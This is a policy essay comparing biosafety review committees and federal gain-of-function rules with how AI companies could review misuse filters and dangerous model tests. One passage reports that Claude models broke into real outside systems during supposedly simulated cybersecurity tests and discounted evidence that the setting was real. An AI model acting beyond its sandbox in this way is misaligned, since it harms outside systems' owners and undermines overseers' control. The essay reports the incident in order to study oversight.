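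This example overstates the filter's benefit, because Righetti's figure covers AI's effect on society as a whole. The filter would prevent fewer deaths, and hold up less research, if people could get the same help elsewhere.

### What a misuse team can use

The team can write out each step of its reasoning and mark every input as measured, borrowed from a similar case or guessed. Doing this for Fouchier's calculation would have shown at once that three rough factors together lowered the result 100,000-fold. The team can then vary each input across its range, one at a time. If a safeguard is justified at both ends of the range, the team doesn't need a more precise estimate. If the decision depends on one guess, the team knows which study to fund.

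Looking for less risky alternatives may be even more useful, since it does not require an exact probability. P3CO's reviewers had to ask whether a safer experiment would answer the same question. A misuse team could ask whether a general explanation would serve a student as well as a detailed one, or whether only verified researchers need the details. The team has more options than a funder, who can't limit an experiment's dangers to certain people.

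The team should not expect estimates of risk and benefit to produce agreement. Fouchier and his critics used the same formula and much of the same data, yet each side could defend its own inputs at length. Inglesby asked the NSABB who would determine whether benefits exceeded risks, and an AI company faces the same question with more money at stake. The company would do better to name that person, and decide how much risk it will accept, before it has a profitable model ready to release.

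## Local review: institutional biosafety committees

At institutions that receive NIH support for work on recombinant or synthetic genetic material, most of the riskier experiments can't start until the institutional biosafety committee (IBC) approves them. The committees grew out of alarm over recombinant DNA in the 1970s. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, counted 1,362 IBCs registered with NIH in September 2019. An IBC acts much earlier than a journal editor, when a refusal can still prevent a dangerous result from being produced.

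### How a project gets approval

Suppose the virologist who wanted to study how a virus evades the immune system has won the grant and now plans to test weakened versions of the virus in mice. The virologist first assesses the risks and registers the project with the committee. In the registration, the virologist names the virus, describes the genetic changes and experiments, and proposes a containment level.

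That proposal draws on two scales, each with four steps. Risk groups rank organisms by the harm they can do to people, based on how severe the disease is, how easily it spreads and whether treatments exist. Biosafety levels describe the laboratory, with stricter barriers and practices at each higher level. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which contains a draft of a new biosafety policy, explains that the two scales are related but not equivalent. Researchers often handle a risk group 3 virus at biosafety level 3, but the right level may be lower or higher, depending on how they have modified the virus and what they plan to do with it.

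Committees may require a laboratory inspection as well as paperwork. Approval at the University of Alabama requires a laboratory inspection within the past year, a risk assessment from the biosafety officer and completed safety training for everyone involved, according to the university's *Project Registration*.

An IBC has at least five members, and at least two of them must represent the surrounding community and have no other connection with the institution. Under the draft policy, the biosafety officer would have to be a voting member if the institution works at level 3 or 4. Members may not help decide on a project they take part in or have a financial interest in, although they can answer questions about it. They would still count towards the quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting. On a committee of five with a quorum of three, two people could therefore make the decision.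 NIH recommends that the quorum include someone from outside the institution but does not require it.

NIH's draft template for meeting minutes (2026) outlines a committee meeting. The members discuss the riskiest procedures, the protective equipment, the staff's training and any vaccinations or medical checks. They then assign a biosafety level and vote. In one example, mice stay at level 2 while they receive a viral vector and for the next 72 hours, then move to level 1.

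The template's example motions are to approve the project as it is, approve it with conditions, or defer it until the investigator supplies more information. Rejection is not among them, which fits a process where the committee and the investigator usually negotiate until the plan is acceptable. If the approval has conditions, someone must check that the laboratory has met them, for example by inspecting its safety cabinets before work begins.

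The virologist needs further approval for any change that could affect the safety assessment. Under the draft policy, approval would last at most three years, after which the virologist would have to register the project again from the beginning.

Institutions must post minutes on a public website for meetings held since 1 June 2025. For earlier meetings, NIH requires them only to supply minutes on request. Institutions may remove trade secrets and details that would compromise security, but not the names of members, investigators or biological agents. According to one set of minutes from Virginia Tech, 18 of the 19 members present approved the minutes of the September 2025 meeting, which the university's lawyers would review before they went online.

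Under the current rules, summarised in NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, an institution has 30 days to report significant problems, violations, accidents and illnesses. It must report immediately if an accident at level 2 clearly exposes someone, or if one at level 3 or 4 may have done so. Colorado State University (2022) relays NIH's advice that small, properly cleaned spills of low-risk agents generally need no report. Under the same advice, the institution, the committee, the biosafety officer and the investigator are all responsible for reporting, and the institution may decide which of them sends the report. If it doesn't decide in advance, each can assume that another has sent it.

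### Laboratory safety and dual-use risk

NIH created IBCs to prevent accidents, so their members ask whether a virus could infect a laboratory worker or escape. But someone could misuse the results even if nothing escaped from the laboratory. NIH's draft policy describes risk assessment in terms of accidental exposure and release, and its template for minutes has no entry for misuse. A committee that considered only laboratory safety could have approved the mousepox experiment without much discussion, because the virus posed no threat to the staff.

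Under the current rules, an experiment that would make a microbe resistant to a drug, and so compromise control of the disease, needs approval from the director of NIH as well as the committee. The draft policy's list of research that needs NIH approval omits this category. The separate policy on DGOF research would have to cover such experiments.

In 2014 the government assigned dual-use review to an institutional review entity (IRE). A university could set up a new body or give the job to its IBC. Investigators working with any of the fifteen listed agents had to refer their projects to the IRE, which decided whether the work was DURC. If it was, the university drew up a plan to reduce the risk and sent it to the funding agency.

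The U.S. Government redefined the IRE in July 2026. It must now have at least five members who know enough life science to review potential DGOF research and have no conflicts of interest with the projects they review. The government encourages universities to include local residents and IBC members but requires neither, so an IRE may consist entirely of the university's own scientists.

The IRE's work now has three stages. Before an investigator submits a proposal that may count as potential DGOF, the IRE helps write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the proposal, the IRE and the investigator prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, which go to the new federal board. Once the agency has funded the work, the IRE checks at least once a year that the investigator is following the plan.

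This arrangement weakens the IRE's independence, because its members help the investigator write the assessment that the proposal depends on. They may see problems the investigator missed, but they may also come to feel that the proposal is partly theirs. The federal board is more independent, though it relies on the same assessment.

The government has also increased the legal risk of giving a false answer. An official at each institution must certify that proposals are accurate, and funding contracts must state that compliance with the policy is material to payment under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their IREs, but the policy is inconsistent about which institutions must have one. One passage covers those that propose or support research with DGOF potential, while another covers all that receive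 any federal life-science funding.

### Missing minutes and an unreported infection

In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked several hundred IBCs for their minutes, which the NIH Guidelines gave the public a right to see. The group's report, *Mandate for Failure*, described committees that refused or sent heavily censored records, and others that had seldom or never met. A committee that never met can't have reviewed anything as a group, though poor records don't prove that a laboratory was dangerous.

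The Sunshine Project later helped uncover a more serious failure. In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught *Brucella*, a bacterium that normally infects livestock and can cause a long, feverish illness in people. Federal rules on especially dangerous pathogens required the university to tell the CDC immediately. The university reported it only in April 2007, after the Sunshine Project asked for its records. Blood tests also suggested that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The CDC suspended the university's work with the most tightly regulated pathogens, and in 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million.

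Texas A&M already had a biosafety committee and a legal duty to report. An outsider with a right to the records made the difference, which is the best argument for publishing such records routinely. Before the 2025 change, anyone who wanted an overview had to request minutes from hundreds of institutions. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organisation, cites reports in *USA Today* and *Undark* that some institutions stonewalled journalists and campaigners.

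In 2022, Boston University and a federal funder disagreed about which experiments the university should tell the funder about. Researchers at the university had made a hybrid of the original COVID-19 virus and the Omicron variant to learn why Omicron caused milder disease. The hybrid killed 80% of infected mice, compared with 100% for the original virus. The university's IBC and the city's public health commission had approved the work. But the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which had supported some of the group's research, said the university had not told it about this experiment in advance. The university replied that it had no duty to, because it had paid for the experiment itself.

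Critics called the experiment reckless, and the university pointed out that the hybrid was less deadly in mice than the virus it came from. The local committee had done its job by reviewing the containment and approving the work, but nobody had clearly made it responsible for deciding whether a wider body should consider the experiment. Under the 2026 policy, universities must report potential DGOF research to their main federal funder even if they pay for it with other money. But they report only once a year, so the funder could still learn of such an experiment after it had ended.

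There is less evidence about how well the average committee works. ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety staff, surveyed people in the field in 2025 and 2026 and published a selection of their comments. These are individual opinions, and biosafety officers have an interest in asking for more authority and money, but the complaints are fairly consistent. Several respondents wanted IBCs to have the same standing as the committees that review research on people and animals. One warned of administrators without laboratory experience "rubber stamping" approvals. Another, in a comment that nine people endorsed, said that laboratory safety standards varied wildly between institutions and wanted NIH to consider safety records when awarding grants.

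Outside members can be hard to find. ABSA International says that rules about how far away they may live and NIH's concerns about possible conflicts of interest leave fewer willing candidates. Money is another problem, especially for small institutions. At a meeting with campus safety managers, NIH (2026) heard that smaller institutions would find it harder to cope with wider duties and that biosafety programmes would benefit from a percentage of each grant.

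### Why keep the review local?

Members of an IBC know things that a national office would have trouble learning. They may know that a laboratory's ventilation has been unreliable or that its most experienced technician has just left. For this reason, NIH would let committees impose stricter conditions than its own, even on research that NIH itself reviews.

A local committee can also advise a researcher before they have invested much money or pride in the original plan. The biosafety officer might suggest a weakened strain or a different room, and the researcher might agree without a formal dispute. Statistics on refusals would not include these changes, just as they did not include the changes that journal editors requested. In its *Tool for the Self-Assessment of the Institutional Biosafety Committee*, NIH (2009) notes that service on an IBC counts towards promotion at many institutions.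 This gives scientists a reason to join, but it also makes them dependent on the institution whose work they judge.

Texas A&M and Boston University are probably unrepresentative, because critics and journalists look for failures and most committees never make the news. The registered laboratories in Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation reported few infections, which suggests that routine precautions usually work. But that count leaves out unreported infections, and it doesn't show how many more there would have been without the committees. Random inspections would give a better estimate of how well committees work than either the scandals or the reported accidents.

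### The August 2026 draft policy

NIH published its Draft Biosafety Policy for Research Involving Biohazards on 19 August 2026 and accepted comments until 19 October. It had not published a final version by early December. The new rules would take effect six months after the final version is published, so the existing Guidelines will apply until at least June 2027. NIH (2026) compares the two sets of rules.

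| | Current Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material | Biomedical laboratory research with most biological hazards to people, including natural pathogens and toxins |
| Who can approve low-risk work | The full committee | One member or a small group, for specified types of research |
| Urgent incident reports | Immediately, for certain exposures | Within 24 hours for serious incidents, with a full report within 30 days |
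| Public access to incident reports | By request, under freedom of information law | On the institution's website |
| Oversight of the institution | Registration of the committee, with annual updates | A written assurance of compliance, which NIH would approve for up to four years |

The wider scope would correct an odd feature of the current rules, which depend on the technique a researcher uses. Adding a harmless marker gene to a laboratory microbe may require the committee's review, while studying an unmodified dangerous virus may not. Many universities already review both kinds of work. The draft policy would require this of every university that receives any NIH funding, even for projects that NIH does not pay for.

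Delegated review would give committees more time for difficult cases. For example, one member could approve work with well-characterised cell lines and would then report the decision to the full committee, which would list it in its minutes. The member could refer a worrying project to the full committee. ABSA International had asked for a similar system, in which the lowest-risk projects might need only registration.

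NIH (2026) has also drafted a standard form for incident reports. The institution would give a timeline, describe any departure from the approved procedures, identify the root cause and explain what it had done to prevent a recurrence. It would also have to say when it would make any outstanding corrections. The report should be in plain language and would name only the principal investigator. Institutions would also post reports of minor incidents, including those they did not have to send to NIH.

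Public reports could make people less willing to admit mistakes. Some of the safety managers who met NIH asked for anonymous reporting, and NIH has proposed a separate national centre for confidential reports of near misses. It would not use these reports to punish an institution unless the incident had caused an infection or a release into the environment. The centre would remove identifying details before analysing the reports.

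Biosafety Now, a campaign group that wants stronger oversight of pathogen research, told NIH (2026) that the rules in the draft policy should apply universally and have a basis in law. As proposed, they remain a condition of NIH funding, so they can't bind a private laboratory that takes no NIH money.

### Jordan's committee for AI research

Sara Jordan, a specialist in public administration at Virginia Tech, proposed an AI research review committee in 2019. She compared the committees that review research on people, animals and recombinant DNA, and concluded that the IBC was the best model because it deals with the greatest scientific uncertainty. Her committee would judge a project's risk of harm, but not its technical quality or the general value of AI.

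Jordan's committee would have at least seven human members with expertise in AI, including at least one from outside the institution. As AI systems became more capable, another member would represent them. Researchers would submit a form describing the system, the people who would interact with it, its network access and its possible dual uses. A senior official would be responsible for the process, and a public register would list the projects, as registers already do for clinical trials.

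She adapted biology's risk groups as well, sorting AI systems by how much they could interfere with people's welfare and capacity to make decisions.

| AI risk group | Possible harm | One of Jordan's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | An algorithm that adjusts a game to the player |
| 2 | Limited, if nobody takes precautions | Autocorrect that weakens people's grammar |
| 3 | Significant | An AI that forms emotional bonds with people |
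| 4 | Irreparable, with no remedy in sight | A superintelligent system that escapes human control |

Projects in higher groups would need more review. Classroom demonstrations would be exempt, and some work in group 1 would require only notice to the committee. A federal committee would also review the most serious projects in groups 3 and 4 and any plan to deploy a system that people could not reliably correct or switch off.

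The structure has held up better than the categories. A chatbot that helps a competent user make a pathogen may not interfere with that user's decisions, so it is hard to place in any of the four groups. Jordan treats dual-use research separately and would prefer the federal committee to handle it. Her design is also weaker than an IBC in requiring only one outsider among seven members, instead of two among five.

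Jordan acknowledges that review boards can become slow and bureaucratic, that powerful interests can capture them, and that frustrated researchers may deliberately ignore them if the boards lack resources or a fair way to appeal. Comments that ABSA International collected suggest that a shortage of resources is still a problem for IBCs, half a century after NIH first issued its Guidelines.

### The companies' own review bodies

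AI companies have also set up internal review, mainly to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) show how this review differs from an IBC's.

| | IBC | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | At least five people, two from outside | An internal Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer |
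| Power | Work that needs approval cannot start without it | Advises the company's leaders | Decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient |
| Higher authority | NIH, for some decisions about containment | The leaders decide, and the board can reverse them | The board and an outside trust receive the decisions |
| Published | Minutes, with limited redactions | Summaries of test results and safeguards | Summaries of its assessments |

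Both companies thus leave the main decision with executives who are also responsible for the business. A university has a similar conflict of interest, but its president can't treat the IBC's vote as mere advice. The companies do have some outside scrutiny. Anthropic's policy, for example, provided for a regular outside review of whether the company had followed its own procedures. That review would help reveal a skipped step, but it would not give an outsider a vote before a risky decision.

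A resignation in 2026 showed how little outsiders can learn about this process. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

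One former employee's judgement does not prove that the company overruled its reviewers, and OpenAI's reply, a general assurance from the organisation under criticism, doesn't settle the question. With minutes like those of an IBC, people outside the company could check whether reviewers had objected, how they had voted and what the company did next. An outside member could also object without risking a job or a stake in the company.

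### Reviewing a company's own dangerous tests

An IBC reviews a planned experiment in a place that the institution controls, so it can inspect the room, change the plan, train the staff and come back later. An AI company can't do any of this when a chatbot user asks about viral genetics. It can't assign a biosafety level or inspect the laboratory, and it may not know whether a laboratory exists. It also receives too many requests for a committee to review.

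AI companies also run dangerous experiments. They test whether a model can help make a biological weapon, sometimes after removing its usual safeguards, and they let models attack computer systems in what should be sealed test environments. These tests have a named person in charge, a written plan and a starting date, so a committee could review them much as it reviews work with a virus.

Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between late July and early September 2026 show what can go wrong. Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that the setting was real.

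A written review might have missed the problem, because the test environment was isolated on paper. Here, as in the CDC's 2014 accidents, someone needed to check whether the danger was contained. An IBC can require such a check as a condition of approval. An AI company could do the same by having an engineer from another team try to reach the internet from the test environment before the model runs.

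The rule on amendments would also be useful. Developers often repeat a test on each new model, and a more capable model may escape an environment that contained its predecessor. A change of model should therefore count as a change to the experiment, even if the rest of the plan is unchanged. The company would also need to renew its approvals much more often than every three years.

NIH's draft incident rules would cover near misses that an AI company might prefer to ignore. At biosafety levels 3 and 4, institutions would have to report equipment failures that could have led to a release, even if the backup systems worked. By the same standard, a company would report an accidental internet connection even if the model had never used it.

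Full committee review at Indiana University typically took almost two months, which would be too slow for a team that runs tests every day. Delegated review could solve much of this problem. A single reviewer could approve a standard test in an environment that engineers had recently checked, leaving the committee to consider new kinds of access or models with their safeguards removed. For tests of biological ability, reviewers would also need to ask the IRE's question about misuse, because a detailed record of a model's successful answers could be dangerous even if the model never left the company's computers.

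An AI company could include two outside members on its committee and still protect sensitive information by asking them to sign non-disclosure agreements, as the U.S. Government already suggests for IRE members who see such information. Enforcement is harder to copy. A university takes its IBC seriously partly because NIH can withdraw its funding, but an AI company that creates a committee voluntarily can also abolish it. The company could make this harder by requiring the committee's approval before its engineers release computing power for a dangerous test, and by publishing any decision to override a refusal.

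## Federal review: from advice to prohibition

Everyone close to a disputed experiment gains if it goes ahead. The investigator gets a publication, the university gets part of the grant, and the funding agency gets research on a disease it has a duty to fight. Even honest people tend to read an unclear rule in favour of a project they want to proceed. Federal review brings in someone with less at stake before an agency pays for the work.

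The Government Accountability Office (GAO) judges such arrangements with a checklist it first applied to nuclear safety. An overseer needs the ability to carry out reviews, technical expertise, independence from the people it oversees, the authority to enforce the rules, and enough openness for outsiders to see how it works. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) applies the checklist to P3CO, the framework that HHS adopted in 2017 for research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens.

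### What the NSABB could and could not do

The NSABB, whose members voted on the bird flu papers, only gives advice. It can't stop an experiment or withhold a grant. It considers questions from the government, which can also change them. In January 2020 HHS asked the board how to balance security against openness when sharing information about enhanced pathogens. Two years later HHS revised the request, and the board reviewed the existing policies instead.

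In 2016, the board recommended an extra review, by people from several disciplines, for research that could create a highly transmissible and highly virulent human pathogen. The government adopted such a review the following year. The board also wanted oversight to cover all such work in the United States or by US companies, whoever paid for it, but ten years later the government still hasn't done this.

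### P3CO, step by step

A proposal went through five steps:

1. Scientists judged its technical merit, as they would for any grant.
2. If an HHS agency was considering funding it, the agency's staff asked whether the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a programme officer looked first and a committee then decided.
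3. If the answer was yes, the agency referred the proposal to a departmental group. The group considered eight criteria, including whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic and whether the laboratory could respond quickly to an accident.
4. The group advised the agency on whether to fund the work and on what conditions.
5. The agency made the decision, wrote any conditions into the grant and monitored the research. It also had to report its decision to the group and the White House.

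Pathogens found in nature were exempt, however dangerous they were. So were disease surveillance and work on producing vaccines.

The group could review only what an agency sent it, and the agency could ignore its advice. While officials were drafting the policy, the National Security Council had decided that only the funding agency could award money or attach conditions to it.

### Four referrals

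By September 2022 the departmental group had reviewed three proposals, all on influenza and from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. Two were bird flu projects that began in 2013 and later came under the funding pause. The group reviewed them in 2018 and they went ahead. It found the third acceptable with extra precautions, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that the group had reviewed four proposals by July 2025. Three went ahead after changes, and the other received no funding.

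The group therefore seems to have influenced the proposals it reviewed. GAO also examined the two bird flu grants and found that their conditions matched the group's recommendations.

It is harder to say whether four was the right number of referrals. Between late 2017 and mid-2024, NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 projects a year involving the agents on the old DURC list. Most of those projects probably didn't enhance the agents, so the small number of referrals doesn't prove that NIH missed cases. Researchers could also avoid the departmental group by removing the disputed part of a proposal, and the count of referrals doesn't include those changes. HHS could answer part of the question by publishing how many proposals its agencies screened, changed and turned down. In 2026, GAO recommended that HHS publish the outcomes of its risk reviews.

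GAO's 2023 audit found two main weaknesses. One was the undefined phrase "reasonably anticipated". An expert told the auditors that some readers could take it to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". NIH officials considered the criteria clear, but officials at HHS and the CDC said more clarity would help. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had written its own guidance, in which it instructed staff to err on the side of inclusion.

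The other weakness was secrecy. HHS would not publish the names or qualifications of the group's members, so GAO could not judge whether they had the right expertise. HHS had a serious reason to withhold the names, because staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. But it could have described the members' qualifications and explained how they applied the criteria without identifying anyone. HHS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations on these two points and had carried out neither by December 2025.

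### The grant that NIH did not refer

The departmental group never saw the best-known case under P3CO, EcoHealth Alliance's research on newly found bat coronaviruses. NIH expected no increase in the danger to humans, and it reasoned that the viruses did not count as potential pandemic pathogens because nobody had shown that they could infect people.

The agency had nevertheless seen some risk. After EcoHealth reported that it had made hybrid viruses, NIH added a condition to the grant's third year that required EcoHealth to stop the work if a modified virus's growth exceeded the original strain's by more than a set amount. Officials told GAO that they chose growth as a warning sign because they had little data on how harmful or transmissible the new viruses were. The precaution was sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the later decision not to refer the grant, since lacking the data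 to predict the outcome is a good reason to ask for a second opinion.

The condition also depended on prompt reporting. The HHS inspector general's audit, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), found that NIH learned of growth above the limit from a late progress report. NIH did not follow up on the missing report until nearly two years after it was due. When NIH staff evaluated the report, they concluded that EcoHealth should have told them about the growth immediately.

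EcoHealth disputes that the report was late and that the experiment showed enhanced growth. The auditors found that someone had started the report on NIH's website in July 2019 but found no evidence of a complete upload at that time. They did not assess the science. Some of the evidence was unavailable by the time of the audit because the Wuhan Institute of Virology, to which EcoHealth had passed part of its funding, had stopped cooperating with EcoHealth's monitoring after the COVID-19 outbreak began.

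Nobody knows what the departmental group would have recommended, though its other cases suggest that it would at least have asked for changes. But even a strict reviewer can't affect a proposal it never receives. If ten projects a year deserve a close look, a perfect panel that receives two of them will catch only two, while a panel that misses three problems in every ten but receives nine of the projects will catch about six.

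The government has sometimes found out about risky plans by luck. In April 2021, an official at a research institution voluntarily told the CDC about planned work that could enhance the virus that causes COVID-19. The CDC thought the risk serious enough that in November it began regulating certain hybrids of that virus and the original SARS virus.

### The July 2026 machinery

The policy that replaced P3CO in July 2026 bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and sends potential cases to a new board, the ITPRB. It also changes who must flag those cases first.

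| | P3CO, 2017 | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who first identifies a project | The funding agency | The investigator, in a written attestation |
| Who routinely checks that answer | Nobody outside the agency | The institution, the funding agency and, through audits, the ITPRB |
| Who reviews the project | An HHS group with undisclosed members | The ITPRB, whose members' names it must provide |
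| Effect of the review | Advice to the agency | Advice to the agency, which may not fund DGOF research |
| Public record | Descriptions of reviewed projects that received funding | An annual report on the board's recommendations |
| Penalty | Ordinary enforcement of the grant's terms | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility |

Each institution certifies that its applications are truthful and attests that the investigator has given the correct answer. The funding agency then looks for dangerous projects that both the investigator and the institution have missed. If the agency wants to fund a potential case, the ITPRB should give its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the full risk assessment, "to the extent practicable".

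The biggest improvement is that a "no" now leaves something to check. Under P3CO, an agency that wrongly decided against referral sent the department nothing. Under the new policy, the ITPRB may randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year. If it audited the full quarter, an investigator who gave four false answers would have about a 68% chance of facing at least one audit:

1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68

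The auditor would still have to recognise the problem. And 25% is a maximum, so the board could comply with the policy without auditing any.

The policy also sets a deadline for reporting unexpected results. An investigator who halts work because it may have become DGOF must tell the institution and the funder within 24 hours. This is much clearer than the duty in the EcoHealth case, where the inspector general had asked NIH to define "immediate" notification. HHS OIG's page for the audit still listed that recommendation as open in July 2026. But the new rule does not define when the 24 hours begin. A biologist who sees one strange result may reasonably want to repeat the test before reporting it, but the U.S. Government can punish a failure to recognise dangerous research as well as a failure to report it.

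The ITPRB is less independent than its name suggests. The funding agencies set it up, receive its advice, and make the final decision, and its members may include government officials. Members must have no conflicts of interest. An agency that ignored the board's finding that a project was DGOF would have to explain why the ban did not apply, which gives the board more influence than P3CO's reviewers had.

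The rule for urgent cases is circular. An agency may request a 30-day review for work that is critical to national security or necessary in a declared emergency, but only if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks, and determining whether they do is a large part of the board's job.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives the agencies 90 days from 20 July to establish the board (18 October) and 120 days to publish their guidance (17 November). Another passage contradicts this by allowing 180 days for the guidance (16 January 2027). In early December it was unclear whether the agencies had met either of the earlier deadlines. Any delay prolongs the wait for scientists whose projects NIH suspended in 2025, because the suspension ends only when both the guidance and the board are in place.

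### Would a ban deter useful work?

The U.S. Government argues that some research should not be done anywhere because its benefits clearly do not outweigh its risks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that HHS praised the policy. A ban also has the practical advantage of relying less on a panel's ability to resist a persuasive proposal.

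For its 2026 report, GAO interviewed eight specialists about the benefits of research that could make a microbe more dangerous to people. Seven thought the research had advanced scientific knowledge, but only four thought it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. GAO chose the eight to provide a range of views, so the even split on vaccines and treatments does not show what scientists in general believe.

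GAO found no accident or outbreak in the literature it reviewed that had definitely resulted from such research. One of the specialists was convinced that such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and another thought a laboratory accident was possible but other explanations were also plausible.

In a statement quoted by CIDRAP, the ASM warned that the policy defines several categories of research broadly and that shutting them down would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, welcomed the pressure on other countries to meet American standards, but would rather invest in safe facilities and training than risk prohibiting research that helps doctors detect and treat disease. The ban also covers work that the government has supported. 虎嗅网 notes that the ban rules out recreating extinct pathogens such as the 1918 flu virus,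 and that a team led by an NIH scientist completed such research in 2012.

The penalties could deter scientists whose work the government would have approved. An investigator who answers "yes" has to prepare two risk assessments and may wait three months for the board, while one who wrongly answers "no" could lose five years of funding, and the government may treat the violation as the employer's too. Scientists can most easily avoid both the review and the risk of penalties by studying something else. Nobody will record the projects they decided not to propose, so the annual reports could understate how much research the policy discourages. Funders could roughly estimate the loss by comparing the number of applications on drug resistance or viral transmission before and after July 2026.

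The policy's wording gives scientists another reason to be cautious. Agencies may fund potential DGOF research after review if the investigator has a risk mitigation plan. But under the policy's definition, such a plan is "not a plan on how to allow" potential DGOF research. Presumably the government means that the plan must change the experiment until the danger is gone. Scientists whose careers are at stake would want the agencies' guidance to confirm this.

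### Private money and computers

These penalties work because most biologists depend on federal money. The government strongly encourages institutions that receive no federal funding to set up similar oversight, and not doing so may count against them if they apply for funding later. The penalties have little effect on a private company that never intends to apply. The government acknowledges that stopping all DGOF research would require new legislation, and it has asked a working group to consider how to handle private funding.

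Nobody seems to know how large the gap is. When GAO asked White House officials how much research on enhanced pandemic pathogens was privately funded, they could not say. They had designed P3CO for federal grants because they understood that most such research was federally funded.

Another gap is that the policy exempts most purely computational research, so a developer can train a model to design new viruses without a review under this policy. The White House's science office will convene a group to monitor how AI and biology are developing together, but this monitoring imposes no requirements on developers.

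### An independent board

Two bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would have gone further by creating an independent Life Sciences Research Security Board, which GAO says would review and approve federal funding for high-risk research. The board could have refused to approve funding, whereas under P3CO and the 2026 policy the agency that wants the results makes the final decision.

Separation would remove one conflict of interest, because the board would have no research programme of its own to defend. But the board might refuse too often, because the public would blame it for an accident in a project it had approved but would rarely hear about a treatment that came late because it had refused a grant. Independence would not solve the referral problem either, since someone would still have to tell the board which proposals were high-risk. The board's power over federal funding also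 would not reach private laboratories.

### What an AI company could adopt alone

An AI company can have the EcoHealth problem too. Suppose a product team wants to relax a biology filter that has annoyed customers. If that team also decides whether the change is important enough for safety review, even a strict review committee may never hear about it. The company could require teams to state briefly in writing whether each change to a filter or model needs safety review, and send the committee every answer, including those that say no.

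Several other parts of federal review would also work without a new law:

| Federal practice | Version for a misuse team | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of negative attestations | Investigators recheck a random sample of the accounts that colleagues cleared | Both groups share the same assumptions |
| A deadline for review | A blocked researcher gets a decision on an appeal within a set number of days | Staff approve doubtful cases to meet the target |
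| Annual reports | The company publishes the number of reviews, refusals and decisions that executives overruled | The company chooses flattering categories |
| Notice within 24 hours | Staff report a serious safeguard failure to a named executive within a day | Nobody outside learns of it |

The audits are probably the most valuable. Accounts that a filter flagged and an investigator cleared are a much smaller group than all users, and a larger share of them are likely to be dangerous. Suppose investigators clear 2,000 accounts in a year and a second team rechecks 500 of them, or 25%, the same as the federal maximum. If the second team finds no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 0.6%, or about 12 accounts. If it finds five, the investigators have probably made about 20 mistakes in all.

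If the team included banned accounts, the audit would also reveal which bans were mistakes. Under the federal policy, the ITPRB audits researchers who reported no danger, but nobody audits projects that an agency abandoned out of excessive caution. A misuse team that refuses legitimate scientists needs to know how often it makes each kind of mistake.

A review deadline needs a rule for what happens if the reviewer misses it. The 2026 policy has no rule for ITPRB reviews that take longer than 90 days, though the agency can't fund the work without the board's review. An AI company should likewise keep a dangerous capability restricted until the reviewer decides. Otherwise a team that wanted to release it could wait for the deadline to pass.

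A company can't make independent review binding on itself. It could appoint outside experts and promise to obey them, but its executives could withdraw the promise when a refusal became expensive. A published contract would make withdrawing more embarrassing, and perhaps slower. Penalties have the same problem. A company can dismiss an employee who lies to its reviewers, but it will not bar itself from selling models for five years, and only someone with power over the company can impose that penalty.

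### Outside checks on AI companies

Government testing institutes provide some of the missing expertise. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both began testing companies' models under voluntary agreements. Their tests have included attempts to bypass safeguards against biological misuse. Such tests can find weaknesses that a company's own staff have missed, and the testers do not profit from a release. But under a voluntary agreement, the company controls the testers' access, much as the funding agency controlled referral under P3CO, and the company can release the model whatever the testers find.

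The European Commission has stronger powers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

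| Outside check | Who chooses the cases | Can it stop the activity? |
|---|---|---|
| P3CO's reviewers | The funding agency | No, they could only advise |
| ITPRB | Investigators and agencies, with random audits | Not by itself, though agencies may not fund DGOF research |
| Testing institutes under voluntary agreements | The company and the institute | No |
| European Commission | The Commission, for models on the European market | Yes, within the European Union |

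The AI Act also handles referral differently from the biology policies. The law presumes that a model belongs in the strictest category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that point. A developer can count operations without predicting what the model will do, which leaves less room for the disagreement that surrounded "reasonably anticipated". However, a smaller model trained on specialised biological data could be dangerous and still fall below the threshold. The law partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate other models, including after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

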